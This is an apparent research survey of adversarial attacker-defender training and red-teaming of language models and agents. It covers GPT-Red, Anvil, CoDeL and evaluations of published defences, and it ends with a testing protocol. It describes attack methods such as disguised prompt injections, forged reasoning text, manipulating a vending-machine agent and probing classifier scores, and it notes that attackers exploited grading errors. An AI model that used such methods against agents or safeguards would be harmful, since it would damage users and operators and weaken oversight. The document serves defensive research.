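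In this table, the best the defender can do is choose among the patches at random, which gives an average of 0 against any attack. A real model has a better option, because it may be able to learn all three patches at once. It would then score 1 in every column and the cycle would end. So this kind of cycling depends on forgetting, which *DACE* (2026) measures as

F(t₀, t) = average over the attacks known at t₀ of (success rate at t − success rate at t₀)

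where t₀ and t are an earlier and a later point in training. *DACE* counts the defender as forgetting if F exceeds a chosen tolerance. In the example, role-play fails completely after its own patch, so F for role-play is 0.5 after the cipher patch and 1 after the translation patch.

The usual remedy is to keep training on old attacks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) stores jailbreaks that the defender handled badly, and goals for which the attacker couldn't write a good jailbreak, for later practice. An attack that the defender has always stopped would never be stored, though later training could still weaken the defence against it.

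A builder can check for cycling by testing saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. If the models are cycling, some early attackers will beat late defenders. Wallace and colleagues ran this test and found that later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender, while early ones were poor.

The attacker's success rate during training is a much less reliable guide, because it can rise while the defence improves. In *CHASE* (2026), it rose from 51% to 62% and then 76% over three rounds, but the successful attacks extracted less harmful help. The attacker's average fell from 0.47 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help an answer gives. Against five attack methods kept out of training, the defender's average on the same scale fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.115 after the third, with most of the drop in the second.

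### From separate rounds to continuous play

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the game in rounds, using a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for each side. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts similar to its earlier successes, and the target answered them. Two reward models, trained to imitate human ratings, then scored each answer for safety and helpfulness. The attacker trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target trained on its own answers that scored well on both measures.

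On a separate set of hostile prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 15.4% after one round and 4.8% after four, a reduction of about 85%. However, the safety model that judged these answers had also selected the training data. Human raters judged that the share fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of just over half. The target's helpfulness scores dropped by 3–4% between the first round and the fourth.

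Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round, when only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts still worked. That left too few successes for another round of training, and they suggested adding other attack methods or human testers. The success rate could have been low because the defender was strong or just because the attacker was weak.

Liu and colleagues replaced the rounds with continuous training. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles and updates after each batch of games. It reasons before each move, but the opponent sees only the resulting prompt or reply. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method cut the success rate of attacks in the public WildJailbreak collection from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks cut the rate to 50.5%, so nearly two thirds of the improvement did not require an opponent that learns.

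Self-play had a clearer effect on the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%.

Training only on the game also made the defender worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4o on a chat benchmark fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training raised the win rate to 38.1%, but it also raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%.

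### One set of weights or two

Liu and colleagues used one set of weights for both attacker and defender. Training took 44–48% longer than training a defender alone but needed no more graphics memory. With shared weights, the attacker also gains from any improvement in the underlying model, so it should stay roughly as capable as the defender.

Wen and colleagues object that using one model for both roles creates conflicting updates to the same weights, since training rewards the model for breaking safeguards as the attacker and for upholding them as the defender. Liu and colleagues reduce this conflict by standardising the rewards separately for each role, a step they found critical. Paulus and colleagues argue that a shared model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe to release as the defender. The conflict can also weaken the attacker, because a model trained to refuse may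 refuse to write attacks.

Using separate models doesn't solve that last problem if the attacker starts from a safety-trained model. Wen and colleagues first trained their attacker on thousands of requests rewritten in 20 styles, with reasoning supplied by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Paulus and colleagues used a Llama model whose refusals had been removed as their attacker.

MAGIC trains the attacker and defender in turn, freezing one while it trains the other. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of jailbreaks from WildGuardTest, another public collection, fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, as scored by the same judge that had supplied the training rewards. Attacks that searched for new jailbreaks succeeded much more often, with GPT-4o as the judge. PAIR succeeded on 25.3% of HarmBench requests, down from 44.4% before training. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of strategies, succeeded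 on 54.7%, down from 75.0%.

Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against a frozen attacker. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the defender from the full game. But it answered only 81.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, while the full-game defender answered 94.5%. Training against a learning attacker seems to have improved the defender's judgement about harmless requests more than its resistance to harmful ones.

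AdvGame trains both models at once and uses a judge that compares two outputs and picks the better one. Paulus and colleagues chose this because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them. The training conversations come from a running average of each model's recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes. On the same Qwen model, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time, and the researchers then changed one component at a time:

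| Version of AdvGame | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full system | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each output separately | 30.8% |
| Newest models instead of running averages | 49.5% |

The learning attacker halved the success rate here but made almost no difference on *HarmBench* (4.7% with it, 5.1% without). The judge and the averaging had much larger effects. Averaging resembles an old remedy for the rock-paper-scissors problem, which is to have each player respond to the opponent's whole history instead of just the last move.

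None of these experiments changes only whether the attacker and defender share weights. The closest is a version of AdvGame that scores each output separately and uses a training method similar to Self-RedTeam's, but keeps two models and AdvGame's rewards. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 22.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam under the same judge. On HarmBench, the figures were 14.9% and 16.8%. Using two models may be better, but the different rewards could explain the whole gap.

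### Several attackers and several guards

A single attacker and defender may settle into one strategy, after which neither learns much. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained four attackers against four defenders. To save compute, each is a small set of weights added to a shared, frozen base model. Every 50 rounds, the program replaces the weakest with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two survivors.

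It is hard to credit a defender fairly when some attacks are easier than others. Pahwa and colleagues have defenders face the same attack and compare their results:

advantage = own reward − average reward of the others that faced the same attack

If two defenders score 0.9 and 0.7 on one attack, their advantages are 0.2 and −0.2. If both stop an easy attack with a score of 1, both advantages are 0, so neither gets credit for facing an easy opponent.

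Pahwa and colleagues developed the method for code review, where the attacker hides a security flaw in a code change and gets no reward unless a real exploit runs. They then applied it to jailbreaks, training the defenders as guards in front of a frozen target model. The finished system uses only the best guard. It cut attack success on WildGuardTest from 36.0% to 4.6%, as scored by a judge not used in training, and raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 2.1% to 3.8%.

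Most of that fall came from ordinary training on labelled examples, which brought the guard to 9.2%. Playing one attacker against one defender brought this to 8.2%, four against four to 5.9%, and the comparison between peers to 4.6%. In the code-review task, the gain over ordinary training nearly disappeared when the attacker was frozen. Pahwa and colleagues don't report the same check for jailbreaks, and WildGuardTest is a fixed set of prompts, so the 4.6% doesn't measure how the guard would do against a new search for jailbreaks.

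They also warn that a defender's training reward keeps rising after the attacker has stopped improving, so they measured progress against earlier opponents and an outside attacker.

### Injected text that takes effect later

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) applied joint training to agents that read untrusted text. They first rewrote 48 injections from AgentDojo so that the harmful action looked like a later step in the user's own task, without changing the attack's goal or position. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, the hardened model mentioned earlier, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against a guard called TSGuard. Both defences had evidently relied on the abruptness of the original injections.

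CoDeL's attacker is a tree search in which another language model writes the injections. The search chooses when to inject, then a type of attack, then the wording. It prefers branches with a high value of

share of attacks that succeeded × average delay before the agent went off course

plus a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. The delay is the number of steps between the agent reading the text and first acting on it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Successful attacks become training cases for the defender, and the search continues against the updated version.

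The defender has separate rewards for safety and for progress on the user's task. It gains 2 points for rejecting an injection and loses 8 for obeying it. It also gains 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step. A defender that rejects the injection and advances the task therefore scores 3.2, while one that rejects it but wastes the step scores −0.5. Without the progress reward, the defender completed 49% of its tasks under attack, compared with 83% for the full system.

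Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against an attacker that was also learning cut attack success on AgentDojo from 36.4% to 4.2%. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained another defender on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. During training, attack success against this defender fell to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero, while the learning attacker still succeeded 3.2% of the time at the end. In the final test, however, the defender trained on fixed attacks let through 9.7% of attacks, more than twice as many as the co-trained defender. Two newer test suites use attacks that adapt to the defence, and these succeeded against the co-trained defender 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. Both suites are built on AgentDojo, so the tasks were familiar even though the attacks were new.

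This table gives the main results for each of the six systems on one model. The last column is the share of harmless XSTest questions answered, except for CoDeL, where it is the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Source | Design | Attack test | Attack success | Harmless requests handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Separate rounds | Their own hostile prompts | 31.4% → 4.8% | – |
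| Liu and colleagues | One model in both roles | WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | Two models taking turns | WildJailbreak | 70.1% → 19.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Two models trained at once | WildJailbreak | 69.6% → 8.5% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| Pahwa and colleagues | Four attackers, four guards | WildGuardTest | 36.0% → 4.6% | 97.9% → 96.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tree search against an agent | AgentDojo | 36.4% → 4.2% | 63.2% → 77.9% |

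The three WildJailbreak rows start from the same Qwen model, yet the attack success rate against it before training ranges from 69.6% to 86.4%, probably because the judges differ. Comparisons within one paper are safer. In their own tests of Self-RedTeam, Wen and colleagues measured 44.2% and Paulus and colleagues measured 41.1%, so each group's system beat it under that group's judge.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

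GPT-Red uses the same idea on a far larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 production model, which they describe as the largest safety training run ever documented. They obtained most of the training tasks by converting ordinary ones. If OpenAI already had a task in which an agent answers email, the team let the attacker edit one of the emails. One round of training has seven steps:

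1. The program picks a task, a starting set of files and messages, and a defender to do the work.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the result of one tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits a final version. The trial runs don't count.
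4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program scores the attacker and the defender.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker may change only one tool result or a small set of unprotected files, not the files that hold the user's standing instructions to the agent. Its input usually includes the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point. After a trial run, it sometimes also receives a full record of what the defender did, often with the probability the defender assigned to each token.

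Programs and language models check each attack, for example to confirm that a forged tool result has the right format and length. For jailbreaks, the checks reject any prompt that already contains the forbidden material and asks only for a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. They also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

These checks don't catch every false success. In one example, the system prompt banned emojis and symbols, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such edge cases. Part of an attacker's success rate on these tasks therefore comes from grading errors.

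### Practice attempts and a changing opponent

The trial runs in step 3 are the main difference between GPT-Red and a model that simply writes an attack. The attacker keeps its draft in a file, sends it to the defender, reads the result and edits the file. It can also write programs that produce many variants. In one published run, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

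Wallace and colleagues compared revising an attack after each reply with best-of-N, using an attacker with no special training and the same number of queries for both methods. Revision succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. PAIR had gained little from longer streams of attempts, so the benefit of revision probably depends on how well the attacker uses the replies.

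In another experiment, the team tested whether the attacker needs to train at all by training defenders against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker with practice attempts, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct prompt injections kept out of training. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn became good at beating that defender but did worse against others, and were more likely to keep repeating one kind of attack.

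In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was training too. The team then used many defenders, including some highly resistant to different types of attack, so that no one method worked on all of them.

An early version of the attacker was trained against nine frozen defenders to test whether it adapted to its opponent. The attacks it found against each defender were then tried on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to each defender. A defender trained only on attacks aimed at another model would probably keep some of its own weaknesses.

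### GPT-Red against people and real systems

Wallace and colleagues compared models with people using scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. They removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants on average when it wrote a single attack without practice, and much better than them when it had practice attempts. GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never does. The contest had already fixed the scenarios and goals, so the comparison didn't test the ability to come up with them.

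GPT-Red also went beyond the contest's style of attack by learning to forge text that resembles the target's private reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's plan as its own. Other researchers independently found the same weakness at about the same time. Early in training, GPT-Red used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions, and it developed these more elaborate attacks later.

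Two further tests were closer to real use. In the first, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that used Slack to run a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the live system: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. In the second, it tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5, given the same tools but not trained as an attacker, did about as well on the easy scenarios but stopped making progress on the hard ones, where GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

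OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but this alone doesn't show that GPT-5.6 resists new attacks. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Its rules also let an attacker control only one part of what an agent reads, whereas a real attacker might plant text in several places.

Attacks spread over several turns are a weak point for the smaller systems too. Self-RedTeam lowered the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that plans a whole conversation, only from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. MAGIC lowered it from 94.9% to 85.4% in its own test.

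## Testing whether the patches hold

Most of the results so far come from fixed collections of attacks, or from the attacker that helped to make the defence. Developers need other tests to find out how a patched system will handle unfamiliar attackers. The table lists five, in order of increasing difficulty.

| Test | Who attacks | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nobody new, since the defender resends old attacks | The patch stops the attacks on file |
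| Fresh search | The attacker that found those attacks, starting again on the patched version | This attacker now fails within a stated budget, or needs more queries |
| Unfamiliar attacker | A program whose attacks played no part in the patch | The patch also covers weaknesses that its own attacker missed |
| Skilled people | Testers with time, a reward to win and some knowledge of the defence | People with that much time and knowledge couldn't beat it |
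| Live traffic | Anyone who uses the product | Real attempts succeed less often than before |

A replay test takes little time, so a developer can run it on every new version. A failure needs fixing at once, but a pass is weak evidence that the patch holds, because the defender wrote the patch knowing the attacks being replayed.

Live traffic comes last in the table, although outsiders may give up sooner than paid testers. Its main weakness as a measure is that the developer can count only the attempts it notices. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess the safety of conversations right after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. A live success rate calculated without these assessments would have left those conversations out.

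### Anvil against human testers

In November 2026 Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that attacks the company's safeguards. The figures here come from a Chinese news report on the announcement, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil starts many separate copies of Claude, which send requests to the target and its classifiers, study the replies and revise their approach over many turns. Researchers can suggest starting strategies.

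Anthropic first compared Anvil with a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The participants spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours trying to get forbidden answers to eight biology questions. They found a severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others. Anvil attacked the same eight questions under three generations of classifiers. It found a more severe jailbreak than the participants had in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched them in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that gave substantial harmful help.

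The second comparison was in computer security, where the target model had to carry out a whole attack in a simulated environment without setting off the classifiers. Outside experts tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic rejected nine because the experts had used a helper model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run attack code. Anvil succeeded in all 24 under the same rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to reach each first success. The rule makes sense for judging one model's safeguards, but criminals can use helper models too, so the 11 reported successes are the better guide to what people could do in practice.

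Anvil completed 118 of 124 security tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated system completed 75 on a similar budget. Some of that lead may come from Anvil's tools, since the previous system couldn't probe the classifiers' scores and lacked tools for exploring complex strategies. Outside attackers don't normally see classifier scores. They would also struggle to run Anvil on a Claude model with its safeguards on, because those safeguards blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request.

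The target's safeguards did increase the number of messages Anvil needed for its attacks. Most of the security tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without the safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them. The largest increase was 28-fold.

Anthropic also compared the strategies. Claude read samples of the human and automated attacks on the biology questions and sorted them into 54 types:

| Found by | Types of strategy |
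|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| People only | 18 |
| Anvil only | 6 |

People used 48 types of strategy and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common. Anvil carried out the shared types better, with a higher average score on 21 of the 30. The 18 types that only people used were mostly weak, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for the six that only Anvil used. These counts come from samples, so a type listed as human-only may well appear elsewhere in Anvil's records.

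### One safeguard and three measures

Anthropic then used Anvil to improve one safeguard, a classifier meant to stop Claude from revealing its hidden reasoning. The attacker gives the target a problem in mathematics, science or programming and tries to make it show the reasoning behind its answer. A leak counts if it is complete enough to pass a set threshold. Anthropic measured successive versions of the classifier using replay, fresh search and live traffic.

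| Measure | Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifier missed | – | 31.5% | 0.4% | 79 times fewer |
| Queries until half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4 times more |
| Queries until half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0 times more |
| Success of extraction attempts in live traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% | 2.3 times lower |
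| Success of extraction attempts in live traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% | No successes left |

A developer who ran only the replay test would conclude that the classifier had almost solved the problem. The fresh search shows a much smaller improvement, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a success rate and the other a number of queries. To put them on the same scale, suppose that every query has the same small chance of success. If half the sessions succeed within m queries, the share that succeeds within q queries is

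1 − 2^(−q/m)

Half the sessions broke the old version on Opus 5.5 within 2,631 queries. With the same budget, about 18% would break the new version (1 − 2^(−2,631/9,003)). For Fable 5.1, the share would fall from 50% to about 21%. By this estimate, the success rate fell by a factor of about 2.5 for fresh searches, compared with 79 for replayed attacks. The estimate is rough because it assumes every query is equally likely to succeed, but Anvil learns during a session, so its later queries are probably better than its first.

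The search also began with known strategies. Anthropic prepared 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut the time for an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order, so it is a good way to compare them. It is a less reliable guide to how hard the classifier is to beat. The head start means the attacks take less effort than they would for a newcomer, but an untried strategy might take even less against the new version.

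Live success on Opus 5 fell by a little more than half, which is close to the fresh-search result for Opus 5.5 and far from the replay result. The match may be a coincidence, since these are different models. Anthropic also made other improvements over the same period, so it doesn't credit the whole fall to Anvil. The strength of the 0% result on Fable 5.1 depends on the number of attempts. No successes in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, and no successes in 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%. The most capable attackers may also have moved to another model once their methods stopped working.

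Human experts also attacked this safeguard and found their first substantial leak after about 102,200 requests, while Anvil found one after 435. 智东西's headline figure of 1/235 comes from this comparison, which rests on a single event on each side and could easily have come out differently. Comparing results at the same number of requests is more reliable. After about 102,200 requests, Anvil had broken at least 38 of 76 tasks, while the experts had only just found their first substantial leak. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally severe.

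### Why a patch can pass the early tests and fail the later ones

A patch made from one attacker's results has that attacker's blind spots. Suppose Anthropic had blocked all 36 types of strategy in Anvil's sample and changed nothing else. Another run of Anvil would find little, but people would still have 18 types left, more than a third of those they used. A real patch would probably weaken some of the 18 too, since strategies overlap, but neither a replay nor another run of Anvil could show how many. The problem may be worse when the attacker, the target and the model that writes the patch are closely related, because they may overlook the same things.

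Using the same judge for training and testing can also make a patch look more effective than it is. If the judge misses harmful help in some unusual form, the defender earns full reward for it. Training may then shift the defender's harmful answers into that form instead of removing them, and the test will still show an improvement. In Ge and colleagues' work, for instance, the safety model's scores improved much more than human ratings did.

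*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) shows one way to check a judge. An outside team attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. The team had five judge models review each apparent success and counted only those that at least four confirmed. This removes false successes but doesn't recover real ones that the first judge missed, because those never reach the panel. Someone also has to check a sample of the apparent failures.

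A patch may also fit the wording of known attacks instead of what makes them work, as Yang and colleagues found with their reworded injections. The same can happen outside security. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test raised its score on that test but not on separate audits.

Some repairs work beyond the tests used to develop them. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the best repairs designed by agents also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A developer can't tell in advance whether a repair will carry over like this, so each repair needs a separate test.

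### GPT-5.6 and who attacked it

OpenAI reported very large gains for GPT-5.6, which it trained on attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues ran several tests, and what each result shows depends on who wrote the attacks and whether the attacker could revise them.

| Test | Attacker | Could it revise its attacks against GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged-reasoning attacks | A trained OpenAI attacker that specialised in them | No | GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% |
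| Attacks, datasets and one whole domain kept out of training | Automated, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks | No | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New attacks in the scenarios of a 2025 contest | GPT-Red itself | Yes | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Original attacks from the same contest | People | No | No genuine successes |

The forged-reasoning result is the most striking, but it is one of the least informative about new attacks because it comes from a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same line of attackers. The comparison also spans several generations of models, and OpenAI had been training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, so the rise from 5.2% to 95.9% isn't the effect of a single patch.

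The second row reports a better test of whether the training carries over. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from every domain and excluded agentic coding from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of these attacks, but nearly half may still have worked on the hardest held-out set. Some of the recorded failures are grading errors or ambiguous cases, which prevent any model from reaching 100%.

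In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red could test draft attacks on GPT-5.6 before submitting one, and GPT-5.6 had no added safeguards. An average attack success rate below 4% is impressive under those conditions, although the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke at least once may be higher. The test was easier for GPT-5.6 than it looks, because GPT-5.6 had already learned from GPT-Red's methods, and GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so its attacks were suited to older targets. OpenAI could run a harder fresh search for attacks by first training GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6.

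The last row is a replay test because people wrote the attacks for the models of 2025 and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. The grader marked only one attack as successful, and inspection showed that this was a grading mistake. None of these four tests let people, or another group's program, search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 itself. GPT-5.6 has therefore done well on the first two of the five kinds of test, but hasn't yet faced the other three here.

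### Twelve published defences under fresh attack

A large difference between replay and fresh search is common. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, prepared four kinds of attack:

- gradient search
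- an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning
- an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the variations
- an online competition for people, with more than 500 participants

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence and tuned it to that defence. The table gives the best automated result for each defence, and the result for fixed attacks where the paper reports one.

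| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | – | 100% |
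| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Three separate guards | – | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Guard | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret | Near 0% | All cases |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | – | 95% |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because each defence faced the benchmark that suited it. But no defence kept the success rate low.

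Data Sentinel is the defence most relevant to attacker-defender games because its detector was trained on a minimax objective, the same form of game as the equation in the previous section, to resist attackers who adapt. A newly trained attacker still got past it every time. RPO's safety prompt had also been optimised against automated attacks. Training a defence against an attacker therefore doesn't guarantee that it will resist others, though both of these games were far smaller than GPT-Red's.

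The automated attacker succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when it knew nothing about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when it had the full description. Against the guards, it also saw each guard's confidence score, which an outsider often can't see. People had less information, but together they still succeeded in every scenario they attempted. On a selected subset of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% and the people in 100%. That comparison favours the people because it sets hundreds of them against a single program.

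Nasr and colleagues didn't limit the attackers' computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Anthropic's classifier for hidden reasoning can be broken both before and after its patches, but breaking it now takes about three times as many queries. A developer who relies on guards to discourage casual misuse can reasonably judge them by the number of queries needed, and Nasr and colleagues agree that guards are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. Whether the defence can fail at all is the right standard for a secret that an attacker needs to steal only once.

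They also point out that even a strong test can't prove a defence robust. A tester can at best try hard and "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Constitutional Classifiers against people

Anthropic's human testers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that the company introduced in February 2025. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on many forbidden questions with only small changes. The prototype resisted them, but it was impractical because it refused too many honest requests and needed a lot of computing. An updated version reduced both problems, but Anthropic's first evidence for its robustness came from synthetic tests, which are weaker than tests by human attackers.

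A public challenge with eight levels followed. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and two used separate jailbreaks for different levels. The classifiers failed once if only a universal jailbreak counts as a failure, or four times if passing every level by any method counts. The first count suits a developer who mainly fears a method that spreads online and works for everybody, while the second suits one who fears a determined expert.

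The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts only one fully successful attack on these classifiers in over 3,700 hours of human testing. It has since developed what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against them.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version, Constitutional Classifiers++, which refuses only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. That standard is hard for an attacker to meet, since a method that worked on seven of the eight would count as a failure. Hours of human testing are also a poor measure of security once attackers can automate the work. In Anvil's later results on Anthropic's production classifiers for biology, a program found severe jailbreaks within two days, all worse than the one that people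 had needed weeks to find.

Human testers are still useful, especially when they know the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave government red-teamers direct access to classifier scores, which let them refine their strategies. The company also found that working with the same outside teams over a long period uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did.

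### When different people build each side

One way to avoid shared blind spots is to have separate groups build the attacker and the defender. In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest for university teams, some teams built attackers and others built the coding models that the attackers targeted.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a platform on which anyone's attacker can play against anyone's defence. Both connect through a simple interface that keeps their inner workings private. All attackers and defences share one target, a chatbot with invented account numbers and codes in its records, so the judge can tell whether the chatbot leaked real entries from those records or made them up. When the defence blocks an attack, the platform still sends the attack to the target and scores the answer without delivering it, which shows whether the blocked attack was dangerous or harmless.

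The platform also records what stopped each attack. The ordinary defence rate counts every round in which the attacker got nothing, while the attributed defence rate counts only rounds in which the defence itself blocked or filtered something. In one run of 30 rounds, a minimal defence had a defence rate of 100% and an attributed rate of 0%, because the target model had refused every attack on its own. A developer who looked only at the ordinary rate when testing a patch this way would credit the patch with the model's own refusals.

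The attacker's success depended heavily on the target model. Shen and colleagues ran the same attacker against the same weak filter on several targets, for 30 rounds each. It never succeeded against one target, probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, but succeeded in 21 rounds against the small model Ministral 3B. (The platform hadn't recorded which model was which, so the researchers worked it out from request logs.) A stronger, multi-stage defence stopped all 30 attacks on Ministral 3B. It was clearly better than the weak filter only on that model, so a developer should test a patch on an easily attacked target as well as on the one it plans to use.

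Single runs were also unreliable. Three runs of one pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If every round had an independent 13% chance of success, a 30-round run would have no successes only about 1.4% of the time. The rounds probably weren't independent, because the attacker received hints based on earlier rounds and could get stuck on a poor approach. The tester therefore has to restart the whole search several times rather than just add rounds to one run.

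Shen and colleagues used only the platform's own attacker in their main experiment. They tested independently published tools against each other in just two short runs, so *ACEA* presents a good tournament design but hardly any tournament results.

### A test protocol

This protocol combines the practices above. No published study follows all of it, and the numbers are suggestions.

1. **Check that the patch is running.** A defence that works in the laboratory may be switched off somewhere else. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports on a gap that lasted 11 months, and no test of the filters themselves would have revealed it.
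2. **Test the old version alongside the new one.** Use the same attackers, budgets and judges for both. Set the pass marks before anyone sees the results.
3. **Replay every confirmed exploit several times.** If an exploit worked one time in five before the patch, it should fail at least 14 times in a row afterwards. With an ineffective patch, that would happen less than 5% of the time.
4. **Run the original attacker again from the start.** Do this at least five times. Report the share of cases it breaks within a fixed budget and the number of queries it needs to break half of them. If the attacker is a trained model, train it further against the patched version first.
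5. **Bring in an attacker that had no part in the patch.** It should come from another group and use a different model and search method. Its results must not reach the people or programs that write the patches until the test is over.
6. **Pay skilled people to attack the system.** Tell them how the defence works, since real attackers may find out. Record the hours they spend, and count partial successes separately.
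7. **Use a judge that took no part in training.** Have people read every apparent success and a random sample of the apparent failures.
8. **Record what stopped each attack.** It could be the patch, an older safeguard or the target's own refusal. Repeat some of the tests on a more permissive target.
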